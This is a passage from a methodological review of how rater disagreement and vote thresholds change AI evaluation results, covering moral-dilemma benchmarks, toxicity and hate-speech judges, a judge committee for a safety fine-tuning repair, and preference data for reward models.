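The commenters read the original posts, but the models read rewrites. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every post to remove the forum's style and kept only the 7.2% of rewrites that it never recognised as coming from the forum. They wanted to prevent models from recalling the original thread or sycophantically siding with the narrator.

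The rewriting did reduce flattery. On the original posts, models matched commenters well when more than 90% supported the narrator, but much less well when more than 90% opposed the narrator. After rewriting, they did about equally well in both cases. This also shows that models did not do well in the top band simply by calling everything acceptable.

But part of the distance between models and commenters may come from the rewriting, which may have changed what the models were judging. Russo and colleagues asked 100 people factual questions about either the original or the rewritten dilemmas, such as who the narrator was and what the dispute was about, and the two groups' answers matched 86–92% of the time. They didn't test whether readers would reach the same moral verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the point of view of posts from this forum, 24.3% of the models' verdicts changed,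 compared with 7.5% after trivial edits. Their study used five verdicts instead of two, so some of those changes would disappear in a two-way comparison.

The commenters are volunteers on an English-language forum who chose which posts to answer, so they are not a random sample of people. They could also read earlier comments before writing their own.

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much other people's verdicts affect moral judgments. Its 2,159 participants judged dilemmas from a forum, and some then saw how the forum's users had split before judging again. Those who saw the split changed sides or became less confident in 15.9% of judgments, compared with 5.3% in a control group that saw no verdicts. The rate was 27.3% for participants who learned that they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the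 majority.

If commenters react in the same way, agreement on the forum overstates how far people would agree independently, and some dilemmas in the top band would belong in a lower one. The experiment can't show how many, because its participants saw a short summary instead of a comment thread. The longer stories in ETHICS have the same weakness, since their 95% agreement rule also relies on verdicts from this forum.

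### Benchmarks that filter for agreement

Many moral benchmarks avoid these problems by leaving out contested items. The 95% rule that ETHICS uses for longer stories would keep at most a fifth of the Moral Dilemma Dataset, the 323 dilemmas in the top band.

A score on the remaining items helps find clear failures. If nearly everyone calls an act wrong and a model calls it acceptable, the evaluator can count that as an error without first deciding how to treat disagreement. Agreement also makes a high score possible, as the coin-toss model showed. But an evaluator can't use such a score to judge whether a model recognises when people are divided. The imaginary model that always follows the majority is only 0.05 away from a perfect match with human opinion in the top band, but 0.45 away in the bottom band.

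The filter may also favour items that require little moral judgment. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) found that many ETHICS items could be answered from factual plausibility or surface cues in the wording. People are unlikely to disagree about such items, so the items easily pass an agreement filter. The researchers selected 500 items that were more demanding, 100 from each of the five ETHICS domains, and had three people label each one.

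Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority on 88.9% of labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7% and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3%. The gap between first and third is about three items, which is too small to rank the three models. Four open models scored between 78.5% and 85.9%.

Two human raters agreed with each other 88.1% of the time. This doesn't show that the leading models do as well as a person, because the human figure compares two individuals, while the models' figures compare a model with a majority, which cancels out some individual mistakes. A held-out rater baseline, which compares each rater with the majority of the others, would be fairer, but a panel of three leaves only two other raters, who may disagree.

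Machidon and colleagues don't report separate scores for unanimous and split items, but their human agreement rate allows a rough estimate of how much a stricter threshold could matter. When three raters choose between two labels, all three pairs agree on a unanimous item and one of the three pairs agrees on a split item. If u is the share of unanimous items, then

u + (1 − u) / 3 = 0.881

which gives u ≈ 0.82. Requiring unanimity would remove about 18% of the items. By the formula in the previous section, this could reverse the order of models up to about 22 points apart on the items that remain. All seven models are within 10.4 points of each other on the full set, so the overall scores alone don't rule out a large reshuffle.

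Which model scores higher varies by domain. Gemini leads Claude by 88% to 82% on justice, while Claude leads by 94% to 89% on whether an excuse is reasonable. With only about 100 items in each domain, chance could explain these gaps. If the gaps are real, an agreement threshold that removes more justice items than excuse items could change which model scores higher overall, because it changes each domain's share of the items. ETHICS uses different agreement rules for some of its domains, so its average could be affected in the same way.

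### Agreement on verdicts and on reasons

Raters can all agree on a label and still disagree about why it is right. In one item from Machidon and colleagues, someone is asked about paying cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." All three raters and every model rejected the excuse. Two raters called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong.

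This difference recurs across the items about excuses. Raters' most common reason was that the excuse was irrelevant (37.9% of their choices), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. An inclusion threshold based on verdicts would not remove this disagreement, because it measures agreement only on the question the raters answered.

The raters often disagreed among themselves about reasons, too. When they could select several principles to explain why an act was wrong, the overlap between two people's selections averaged 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was slightly lower between a person and a model, at 0.35, and much higher between pairs of leading models, at 0.69. Russo and colleagues also found that models' reasons were more uniform than people's. In the Reddit dilemmas, ten values accounted for 81.6% of the values that models mentioned but only 35.2%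 of those that people mentioned.

Unanimity among three raters can also reflect a local view. In another item, someone sells a customer a nice truck and expects the customer to recommend the business in return. All three raters found this reasonable, but the three leading models did not. An inclusion threshold would keep this item and count the models as wrong. Yet the study drew its raters from a pool of only five people with a broadly Central European background, and a larger or more varied panel might well have split.

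### Benchmarks of contested items

MoralChoice, a 2023 benchmark by Scherrer and colleagues, includes both clear and contested scenarios, labeled as low and high ambiguity. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares models with people on scenarios from the high-ambiguity part. GPT-4o-mini matched the human choice most often, in 65% of cases, while Claude 3 Haiku matched it in 45%. But Claude 3 Haiku's answers were near an even split at a rate of 0.5, much closer to the human rate of 0.6 than the GPT models' rates of 0.2 or less.

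For the same scenarios, the better model therefore depends on whether the evaluator uses a pooled label or a soft label. Being undecided isn't enough for a good match, however. Some other models were about as undecided as people but matched the human choice only 30–35% of the time, which the study attributes to random noise.

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) went further and kept only questions without a consensus, setting a maximum level of agreement instead of the usual minimum. They took a set of moral stories with 25 yes-or-no answers each and selected the 43 on which no more than 70% of raters agreed. They added 100 posts from r/AmItheAsshole on which at least ten raters had split about evenly, and questions about other subjects, such as social norms and politics.

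The researchers measured how often five models remained neutral in different roles. A model could answer the question itself, with "debatable" as an option, or judge two short arguments for opposite sides. As a judge, it either gave each argument a separate score or compared the two directly, and equal scores or a declared tie counted as neutral. In a fourth role, it judged a longer debate. These are the results for the 100 Reddit posts:

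| Model | Answers directly | Scores each side separately | Compares the sides | Judges a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.0% | 85.7% | 26.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 37.7% | 10.7% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 32.0% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.5% | 32.3% | 0.7% | 59.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.0% | 40.3% | 26.7% | 25.5% |

Which model is most neutral depends on the role. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranks first when it scores each side separately and last when it judges a debate. The ranking also differs between the two sets of moral dilemmas. When answering directly, Claude is slightly more neutral than GPT-4o on the Reddit posts, but GPT-4o is much more neutral on the 43 moral stories, at 84% to Claude's 40%. Both sets contain contested items, so a model's rank on one set of contested questions may not hold on another with similar annotator agreement.

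These rankings measure neutrality, not accuracy. Equal scores may mean only that both arguments were well written, and Radharapu and colleagues found that judges gave most arguments high marks. They also point out that a neutral answer isn't always appropriate when people disagree about a question.

The benchmark also has no comparison set of items that people agree on. Mistral 7B called 99% of the Reddit dilemmas debatable, but it might have said the same of a question that nearly everyone answers alike. To find out whether a model recognises disagreement, an evaluator would have to test it in the same role on both contested and uncontested items.

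## Studies of harmfulness labels

Harmfulness labels often lead directly to a yes-or-no decision, even when raters disagree. A platform removes a comment or leaves it up, and an evaluator either counts a model's reply as harmful or doesn't. Most of the evidence concerns the judges and classifiers that assign these labels rather than the target models.

### Forced choice and response sets

Guerdan and colleagues studied how evaluators choose a judge. Evaluators usually pick the one that most often matches the raters' majority label. The raters normally make a *forced choice*, giving one answer even if they find two reasonable. If they instead select every answer they find reasonable, their selections form a *response set*. For toxicity, the options were "very toxic", "toxic" and "not toxic".

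When both answers seem reasonable, a good judge may look bad because it picks a different one than people do.

In a hypothetical set of 100 comments, people agree that 10 are toxic and 50 are not, and they find both answers reasonable for the other 40. When forced to choose, they call those 40 "not toxic". Judge A rates only "not toxic" as reasonable for the 40. Judge B rates both answers as reasonable, as people do, but picks "toxic" when forced to choose.

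| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments called toxic in a forced choice | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Match with people's forced choices | – | 100% | 60% |
| Comments for which "toxic" is a reasonable answer | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Match with people on whether "toxic" is reasonable | – | 60% | 100% |

Standard validation would select Judge A. A platform that wants to catch everything people could reasonably call toxic would do better with Judge B, because Judge A would miss 40 of the 50 comments.

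But Judge B is better only for that purpose. If the platform wants to remove only the comments people would call toxic when they have to decide, Judge A makes no errors and Judge B removes 40 comments too many. Guerdan and colleagues treat the response set as the true record of a rater's view and the forced choice as a distortion of it. Someone who thinks a forced choice is useful because it makes raters weigh the two answers against each other would rely less on their results.

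### The cutoff in filtering and counting

An evaluator using response sets still needs a vote threshold, which Guerdan and colleagues express as a share of raters, τ. At τ = 0.5, a comment counts as toxic if at least half the raters include a toxic label among their reasonable answers. The same cutoff applies to the judge, which rates each item ten times so that its answers also form a distribution.

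They then measure how well a judge performs at two jobs. In *content filtering*, the judge decides which outputs to block. In *prevalence estimation*, it estimates how common toxic outputs are. The measures are

- Decision consistency = share of items on which the judge and the raters fall on the same side of τ
- Estimation bias = share of items the judge counts as toxic − share the raters count as toxic

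A judge can accurately estimate the overall rate of toxic comments while misclassifying many individual ones. If it wrongly flags 10 comments out of 100 and misses 10 toxic ones, its estimation bias is zero because the errors cancel out. Its decision consistency is only 80%, since it misclassifies 20 comments.

The choice of τ can also change which judge looks better. Suppose 40% of raters accept "toxic" for a group of comments, while one judge accepts it in 55% of its answers and another in 10%. At τ = 0.5, the raters' verdict is "not toxic", so the second judge is right and the first is wrong, even though the first judge's share is closer to the raters'. At τ = 0.4, the verdict becomes "toxic", so the first judge is right and the second is wrong.

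Guerdan and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If one measure of a judge's performance does not always rise when another does, the two measures will rank some pair of judges in opposite orders on some set of ratings. The proof shows only that such conflicts exist, so experiments are needed to find out how common they are.

### Simulated response sets

The datasets in those experiments contain only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the raters' response sets. They introduced a number, β (beta), for the share of raters answering "not toxic" who would also have accepted "toxic". If a share p of raters chose "toxic", then

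share accepting "toxic" = p + β(1 − p)

A comment therefore counts as toxic when p is at least (τ − β) / (1 − β). Raising β has the same effect as lowering the vote threshold. The table shows how many of five raters must choose "toxic" when τ is 0.5.

| β | Smallest share choosing "toxic" | Votes needed on a panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 3 |
| 0.2 | 38% | 2 |
| 0.3 | 29% | 2 |
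| 0.4 | 17% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness of the simulation. Guerdan and colleagues use the same β for every item in a task, so a comment that no one called toxic gets the same allowance for hidden doubt as one that raters disagreed about. When β reaches τ, every comment counts as toxic, including the harmless ones. Real raters would presumably accept "toxic" more often for a borderline insult than for a harmless comment.

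The researchers could measure β directly for the judges, which gave both a forced choice and a response set for each item. It varied widely, ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 when the judges rated the fluency of summaries, for example. For the human raters, the researchers tried values across the judges' range. No one knows where the human value for toxicity lies in that range, and the table shows how much the results depend on it.

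On toxicity, standard validation ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first of eight judges and Mistral Small seventh, but Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the simulated human decisions than Mistral Small's. For the fluency of summaries, picking the judge that scored best on one common agreement measure (GPT-3.5 Turbo) instead of the least biased one (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) increased estimation bias by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one of the language-inference datasets, standard validation and the practical test picked the same judge. The 31% mentioned earlier comes from the final version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, and is the maximum over 11 tasks and nine commercial models.

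The toxicity result applies to contested comments. Guerdan and colleagues sampled comments with an "observed agreement level" of 0.2 to 0.5. This is presumably the share of raters who chose a toxic label, since the share choosing the most common of three labels can't fall below a third. At τ = 0.5, hardly any of these comments count as toxic when β = 0, but all of them do when β = 0.375. This sample is therefore about as sensitive to β as a sample can be, and changing β would have less effect on a typical set of comments, most of which are clearly harmless.

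The best remedy in the experiments was to compare the share of people who accept each answer with the judge's share, using the mean squared error. A small extra sample, in which raters answered the same items as both forced choices and response sets, was enough to estimate β and came close to the result with full response sets. When only forced choices were available, measures that compare whole distributions tended to select better judges than measures based on majority labels. The best distribution measure stayed close to the response-set method until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

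A judge's bias would have to differ enough between target models to change their ranking. For example, if raters would count 12% of one model's outputs and 9% of another's as toxic, and the judge underestimates the first rate by 5 points and the second by 1 point, it reports 7% and 8%. Guerdan and colleagues measured each judge's bias on a whole task, not separately for each target model, so their results show that this could happen but not how often it does.

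### German TikTok posts

The clearest reported reversal between items with high and low agreement comes from content moderation. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested six open models on 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all about the 2024 state election in Saxony, Germany. Human raters had answered five yes-or-no questions about each post, and the models received the same guidelines.

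The researchers split the questions at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.667, a conventional minimum for reliable data. Raters agreed well on whether a post was political (0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74). They agreed less on whether it was mainly meant to entertain (0.55), whether it was intolerant (0.48) and whether it encouraged reflection (0.38).

For the two agreed questions, models were scored by F1 against the majority label, with higher scores being better. For the three disputed questions, the reference was a soft label, the share of raters who said yes. The main measure for these questions was the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between that share and the share of a model's five answers that were yes, so lower scores are better. If 60% of raters call a post intolerant and a model does so in all five answers, that post contributes 0.4², or 0.16.

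| Model | Political (F1) | Saxony (F1) | Intolerant (Brier) | Entertaining (Brier) | Reflective (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 3B | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

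Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models do best where people agree, while medium-sized models often do better where people disagree. The scores only partly support this. The 7B Qwen model ranks last of the six models on both questions where people agree and first on intolerance, one of the three disputed questions. But the 72B Qwen model beats it on the other two.

The Gemma models don't reverse in this way. The 12B model is much better than the 27B model on intolerance and entertainment, slightly better on Saxony, and tied on political content. It is the better model on most of the test, and its small deficit on reflection (0.26 against 0.25) is no evidence of a pattern.

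Which model family does better also depends on the question, though the paper doesn't discuss this. Gemma 27B beats the much smaller Qwen 3B on both questions that annotators agreed on, narrowly on political content and widely on Saxony. Qwen 3B leads by 0.08 on both intolerance and entertainment, and the two models tie on reflection.

These reversals may have little to do with disagreement, because the study compares different questions rather than different posts within the same question. Recognising a reference to Saxony requires local knowledge, while recognising intolerance requires understanding insults and stereotypes. A model could be good at one and bad at the other even if raters agreed equally well on both.

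The change of measure is a second problem. F1 depends on the majority label, while the Brier score depends on how often a model labels posts positive and how much its labels vary. Suppose half the raters called a quarter of the posts intolerant, and no one objected to the rest. A model that always answered "no" would have a Brier score of 0.06, better than any score in the table, but would detect no intolerance. Qwen 7B does seem to tend toward "no" on political content, where it missed 28% of the positive posts and the other models missed at most 5%. The same tendency might have improved its score on intolerance.

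Ruiz and colleagues also compare the two distributions for the disputed questions using a second measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They write that the 72B Qwen model was best in four of six cases, counting each question once per measure. The two measures never rank two models from the same family in opposite orders, so the six cases amount to three questions.

The researchers suggest that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, may make models too confident to reflect a divided panel. This would fit the results on moral dilemmas in the previous section, where models often repeated one verdict. But it doesn't explain why the 7B model did much better than the 72B model on only one of the three disputed questions, since both were instruction-tuned.

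An evaluator who kept only the questions with agreement above 0.667 would have dropped the question about intolerance, which is the closest to the purpose of moderation. Of the three disputed questions, it is also the one on which the models differ most. Dropping it would remove an entire concept from the test, whereas applying an inclusion threshold to individual posts would keep the posts on which raters agreed.

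### A committee of judges

Vote thresholds also apply when several judges replace human raters. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, used three judges to test a repair for models that had become less safe through fine-tuning (further training for a particular task). The repair is a small change to the model's weights that strengthens its tendency to refuse harmful requests. For the main results, they used the label that at least two judges chose, and they treated other ways of combining the labels as a robustness check.

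When several judges label each reply, the apparent effect of a repair can depend on how many votes are needed to count a reply as harmful. In a hypothetical test of 100 prompts, judges 1 and 2 flag the same 20 replies before the repair, and judge 3 flags none. After the repair, judges 1 and 2 flag the same 10 replies, and judge 3 alone flags 15 others. The count falls from 20 to 10 if two votes are needed, but rises from 20 to 25 if one is enough.

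| Rule for calling a reply harmful | Before | After | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 alone | 20% | 10% | 10 points safer |
| Judge 2 alone | 20% | 10% | 10 points safer |
| Judge 3 alone | 0% | 15% | 15 points less safe |
| At least one judge | 20% | 25% | 5 points less safe |
| At least two judges | 20% | 10% | 10 points safer |
| All three judges | 0% | 0% | no change |

The repaired and unrepaired versions can be compared as if they were two target models, and their ranking reverses when the threshold changes from one to two, as it did for models X and Y. An evaluator who used only judge 3 would report that the repair made the model more dangerous.

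Majority voting offers little protection if two of the three judges make the same mistake. Han and Takahashi's committee consists of Qwen3.5-27B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b-it, so the two smaller models can outvote the largest. The small multimodal safety sample described earlier suggests that replies on which such a committee disagrees deserve particular caution.

How much the rule could matter depends on the size of the effect. Han and Takahashi found that the safety scores of eight fine-tuned models in the Llama 3.2 1B family had fallen by an average of 4.9 points on a 100-point scale. The repair raised them by 8.5 points. A few disputed labels would not reverse an effect of that size, but a judge with systematically different standards might.

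Some individual comparisons are much closer. DynaGuard-1.7B, one of the fine-tuned Qwen models, scored only 0.46 points higher on safety than its base model. The safety score averages five benchmarks, and the researchers held out about 40% of each benchmark's prompts for testing, or about 128 of HarmBench's 320. Changing the label of one HarmBench reply therefore moves the overall safety score by about 0.16 points, so three such changes could erase DynaGuard's lead.

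The judges also help to build some versions of the repair. In these, the original model answers a set of prompts, the judges sort the answers into harmful and harmless, and the difference between the two groups determines how the weights change. A stricter vote threshold would change the groups and therefore the repaired model, so relabelling the finished model's replies would capture only part of the threshold's effect. The version that the researchers use for most of their headline results avoids this problem because it groups prompts by benchmark instead.

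### Rare hate speech

Vote thresholds can have especially large effects on estimates of how common a rare harm is. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) collected the largest set of human labels for hate speech for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They sampled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, and three trained native speakers independently labelled each tweet. They estimate that 0.29% of tweets were hateful under Twitter's policy at the time.

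As the F1 example showed, even careful raters produce many false alarms when harm is this rare. Suppose each rater catches 70% of hateful tweets, wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, and makes mistakes independently of the other raters. For 100,000 tweets, 290 of them hateful, the results would be as follows.

| Raters who must flag a tweet | Tweets labelled hateful | Share of them that are hateful | Estimated rate of hate speech |
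|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1,770 | 16% | 1.77% |
| 2 of 3 | 235 | 97% | 0.23% |
| 3 of 3 | 99 | almost 100% | 0.10% |

The estimate varies by a factor of almost 18 for the same tweets and ratings. A classifier that found exactly the 290 hateful tweets would appear to miss most of the hate speech at a threshold of one, and to flag nearly three times as many tweets as it should at a threshold of three. For rare harms, accepting a single objection creates a practical problem of false alarms, whether or not a minority's objection should suffice.

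In practice, raters' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A crude tweet that attacks no protected group may mislead several raters at once, so a threshold of two would let through more false alarms than the table suggests. Tonneau and colleagues report that even people agree only moderately on borderline cases of hate speech, and agree more on extreme ones.

Other conclusions from the same labels can be much more stable. The study's main finding is that only 20.4% of hateful tweets had disappeared five months later. Removal was unrelated to how confidently raters had flagged a tweet as hateful. If tweets flagged by one, two or three raters disappear at similar rates, the threshold makes little difference to the removal rate. The researchers caution that this test could detect only large differences because hateful tweets are so rare.

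False alarms also distort the apparent removal rate less when harmful tweets and other tweets are removed at similar rates. By one of the study's estimates, hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than the rest. In the hypothetical example, 84% of the tweets labelled hateful at a threshold of one are false alarms, yet the apparent removal rate would fall only from about 20% to 18%. Scams were 29 points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets. With a gap that wide and the same error rates, the apparent removal rate would drop from about 46% at a threshold of two to 22% at a threshold of one.

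This is evidence about a platform's enforcement, so it doesn't show whether a ranking of AI models would be equally stable. Tonneau and colleagues did test AI classifiers on the tweets, but none found most of the hate speech without also flagging many harmless tweets. GPT-5.1 could achieve high recall only with very low precision. Systems that gave each tweet a score were more useful for sorting, since about half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. A moderation team can review tweets from the highest score down without first choosing a cutoff, but reviewers still need a rule for handling their disagreements.

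### Hateful or merely offensive

Many of the classifiers' errors involved offensive tweets that used profanity or aggression without attacking a protected group. On average, such tweets made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets that scored highest for hate. People also have trouble distinguishing offensive posts from hateful ones. In HateXplain, a 2021 dataset in which three raters labelled each social media post as hateful, offensive or normal, 42.6% of the disagreement was between hateful and offensive.

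The level of agreement therefore depends on which categories the evaluator combines. Suppose one rater calls a post hateful and two call it offensive.

| Question | Votes | Majority label | Agreement level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it hateful, offensive or normal? | 1 hateful, 2 offensive | offensive | 2 of 3 |
| Is it hateful? | 1 yes, 2 no | not hateful | 2 of 3 |
| Is it hateful or offensive? | 3 yes | hateful or offensive | 3 of 3 |

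An inclusion threshold of unanimity would keep the post only for the third question. Combining the two categories in this way would remove the 42.6% of disagreement between them without any rater changing their mind. Civil Comments similarly counts "toxic" and "very toxic" votes together. Combining categories suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a reply is unpleasant in any way, but not one who needs to separate rudeness from hatred.

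With three raters, an evaluator has only three vote thresholds to compare, and one rater's mistake can move an item across a threshold. DICES, a dataset that researchers at Google and elsewhere released in 2023, has much larger panels of raters, who differ in age, gender and ethnic background and judged conversations between people and a chatbot for safety. In one part, 123 raters labelled all 350 conversations. If half of all possible raters would call a conversation unsafe, the share who do so on a random panel of 123 has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 22 on a panel of five. The number of raters a test needs also depends on how many items it has.

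With panels of this size, researchers can compare thresholds such as 20%, 40% and 60% without most of the difference being due to chance. They can also set separate thresholds for different groups of raters, for which panels of three or five are too small. But the DICES conversations came from a single family of chatbots that is now several years old. The dataset can show how a judge's agreement with human raters changes with the threshold, but not whether the ranking of today's target models would also change.

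## Studies of preference data

Developers often align language models using comparisons between replies. A rater reads a prompt and two replies, then picks the better one or, if the form allows, marks a tie. Developers use these choices to train *reward models*, which score replies to predict which ones people will prefer. They then train the target model to write replies that score highly. Benchmarks test reward models and judges on the same kind of data, and count an answer as correct if it matches the raters' choice.

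### From votes to a correct answer

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a benchmark for judges of replies about images. For open-ended prompts, three raters compared each pair of replies, and the benchmark includes a pair only if at least two raters preferred the same reply.

| Votes of the three raters | Result |
|---|---|
| A, A, A | A is the correct answer |
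| A, A, tie | A is the correct answer |
| A, A, B | A is the correct answer |
| A, tie, tie | the pair leaves the test |
| A, tie, B | the pair leaves the test |

The agreement level alone doesn't distinguish conflict from indifference. The third and fourth rows both have an agreement level of 2 of 3, but the rule keeps the pair on which raters hold opposite views and drops the pair on which nobody prefers B.

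Other designers exclude examples on which raters disagree. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) discarded 15% of their instances because the three raters had conflicting preferences. The original release of HelpSteer2, a widely used training set, also left out pairs with high disagreement.

### Why raters prefer different replies

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual ratings in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies. Four raters compared each pair and said whether the reply they preferred was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including those missing from the original release. Three to five raters scored each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a one-point difference between the replies as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

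They called a pair *diverging* if raters preferred different replies and at least one preference was significant. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Raters significantly preferred opposite replies in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. *PLC-DPO* (2026) instead sorts MultiPref into unanimous pairs, pairs with a dissenting minority and pairs for which "tie" was the most common answer.

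Zhang and colleagues then read samples of diverging pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
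| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual mistakes and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Matters of taste and unclear prompts cause disagreement much more often than errors do, so Zhang and colleagues reject the usual assumption that disagreement is noise. The exact shares are less certain because they come from small samples and the researchers themselves agreed moderately on the causes, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

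The two datasets differ most on refusals. An inclusion threshold would mainly remove disputes about style from HelpSteer2, but from MultiPref it would also remove many disputes about when and how a model should refuse. A safety evaluator may want to keep those.

### Reward models and judges on split pairs

Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores of two replies into a probability:

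P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Zhang and colleagues argue that when people disagree about two replies, a reward model should score them about equally, or at least closer together, and a judge should call a tie. Equal scores correspond to a 50% chance that a person prefers the first reply, and a one-point lead for that reply corresponds to a 73% chance.

The researchers tested several reward models and a judge. The table shows how often the judge named a winner and the average score gap for one reward model, which they trained on pooled helpfulness scores.

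| Type of pair | Reward model's score gap (HelpSteer2) | Judge names a winner (MultiPref) | Judge names a winner (HelpSteer2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 1.57 | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed tie | 0.86 | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 1.22 | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly diverging | 1.34 | 76.0% | 65.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model treat diverging pairs much like agreed preferences. The judge's results on MultiPref clearly support this. The HelpSteer2 evidence is weaker because the figures for all diverging pairs fall about halfway between those for agreed preferences and agreed ties.

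The researchers also tested whether a small score gap could identify strongly diverging pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The researchers' own models, which predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score, reached 0.58 to 0.65 and picked the preferred reply about as well as the standard models. Even at 0.65, a model gets about a third of the AUROC comparisons wrong. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops the range-based approach further, using soft labels made from several ratings per pair.

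### Removing divisive prompts

A judge that always names a winner can favour one kind of target model. On diverging pairs in which one reply complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying reply in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. When both replies refused, one that plainly stated an inability to help lost 71% of the time and won 22%. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time. A model that gives short refusals would therefore lose many comparisons on which people disagree.

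Zhang and colleagues searched WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests scored by a judge, for prompts whose replies would divide raters. WildBench has no panel of raters for each prompt, so they used one of their reward models to predict how divisive the replies of five leading models would be. They then read the 50 prompts predicted to be most divisive, the top 5%. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying reply every time. Another eight prompts were unclear. In six of these, a model asked for clarification, and its reply lost in five of the six.

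The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, but they don't report how the target models rank without them. By the formula for inclusion thresholds, removing 5% of prompts could reverse the order of two models only if their scores were within about 5 points of each other on a 100-point scale. The effect is probably smaller. Refusing on all 21 prompts and losing every comparison would lower a model's score by about 2 points in a test of 1,000 prompts, which would change its rank only if another model's score was close.

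Removing the prompts also removes evidence about caution. An evaluator could instead keep them and score the responses against a stated policy. Zhang and colleagues mention a policy of refusing whenever any user thinks the model should, which is a vote threshold of one. Under that policy, the refusals the judge marked down would be correct.

### Whether the order of models changes

Few reward-model benchmarks report results by agreement level. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 25 ratings for each of 500 pairs of replies to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They then calculated the rank correlation between each model's preferences and the raters' average preference, first on all pairs and then on the more disputed ones. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match perfectly, and 0 means they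 are unrelated. The models used as judges were GPT-4o and Prometheus, each with one set of instructions asking for overall quality and another asking for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty ("HHH").

| Model | All 500 pairs | 425 most disputed | 375 most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward models** | | | |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.404 | 0.249 | 0.220 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 0.246 | 0.157 | 0.167 |
| Skywork 27B | 0.172 | 0.043 | 0.094 |
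| Nemotron 70B | 0.164 | 0.060 | 0.067 |
| Skywork 27B v0.2 | 0.158 | 0.078 | 0.059 |
| QRM 27B | 0.054 | 0.002 | −0.022 |
| **Judges** | | | |
| GPT-4o, overall | 0.239 | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| Prometheus, HHH | 0.169 | 0.098 | 0.068 |
| GPT-4o, HHH | 0.167 | 0.053 | 0.029 |
| Prometheus, overall | 0.125 | 0.060 | 0.073 |

The two best reward models stay in first and second place. Skywork drops from third to fifth on the 425 most disputed pairs, then returns to third on the 375 most disputed, which looks like chance. With 375 pairs, the standard error of a correlation this small is about 0.05, which is larger than most of the gaps between the lower-ranked models.

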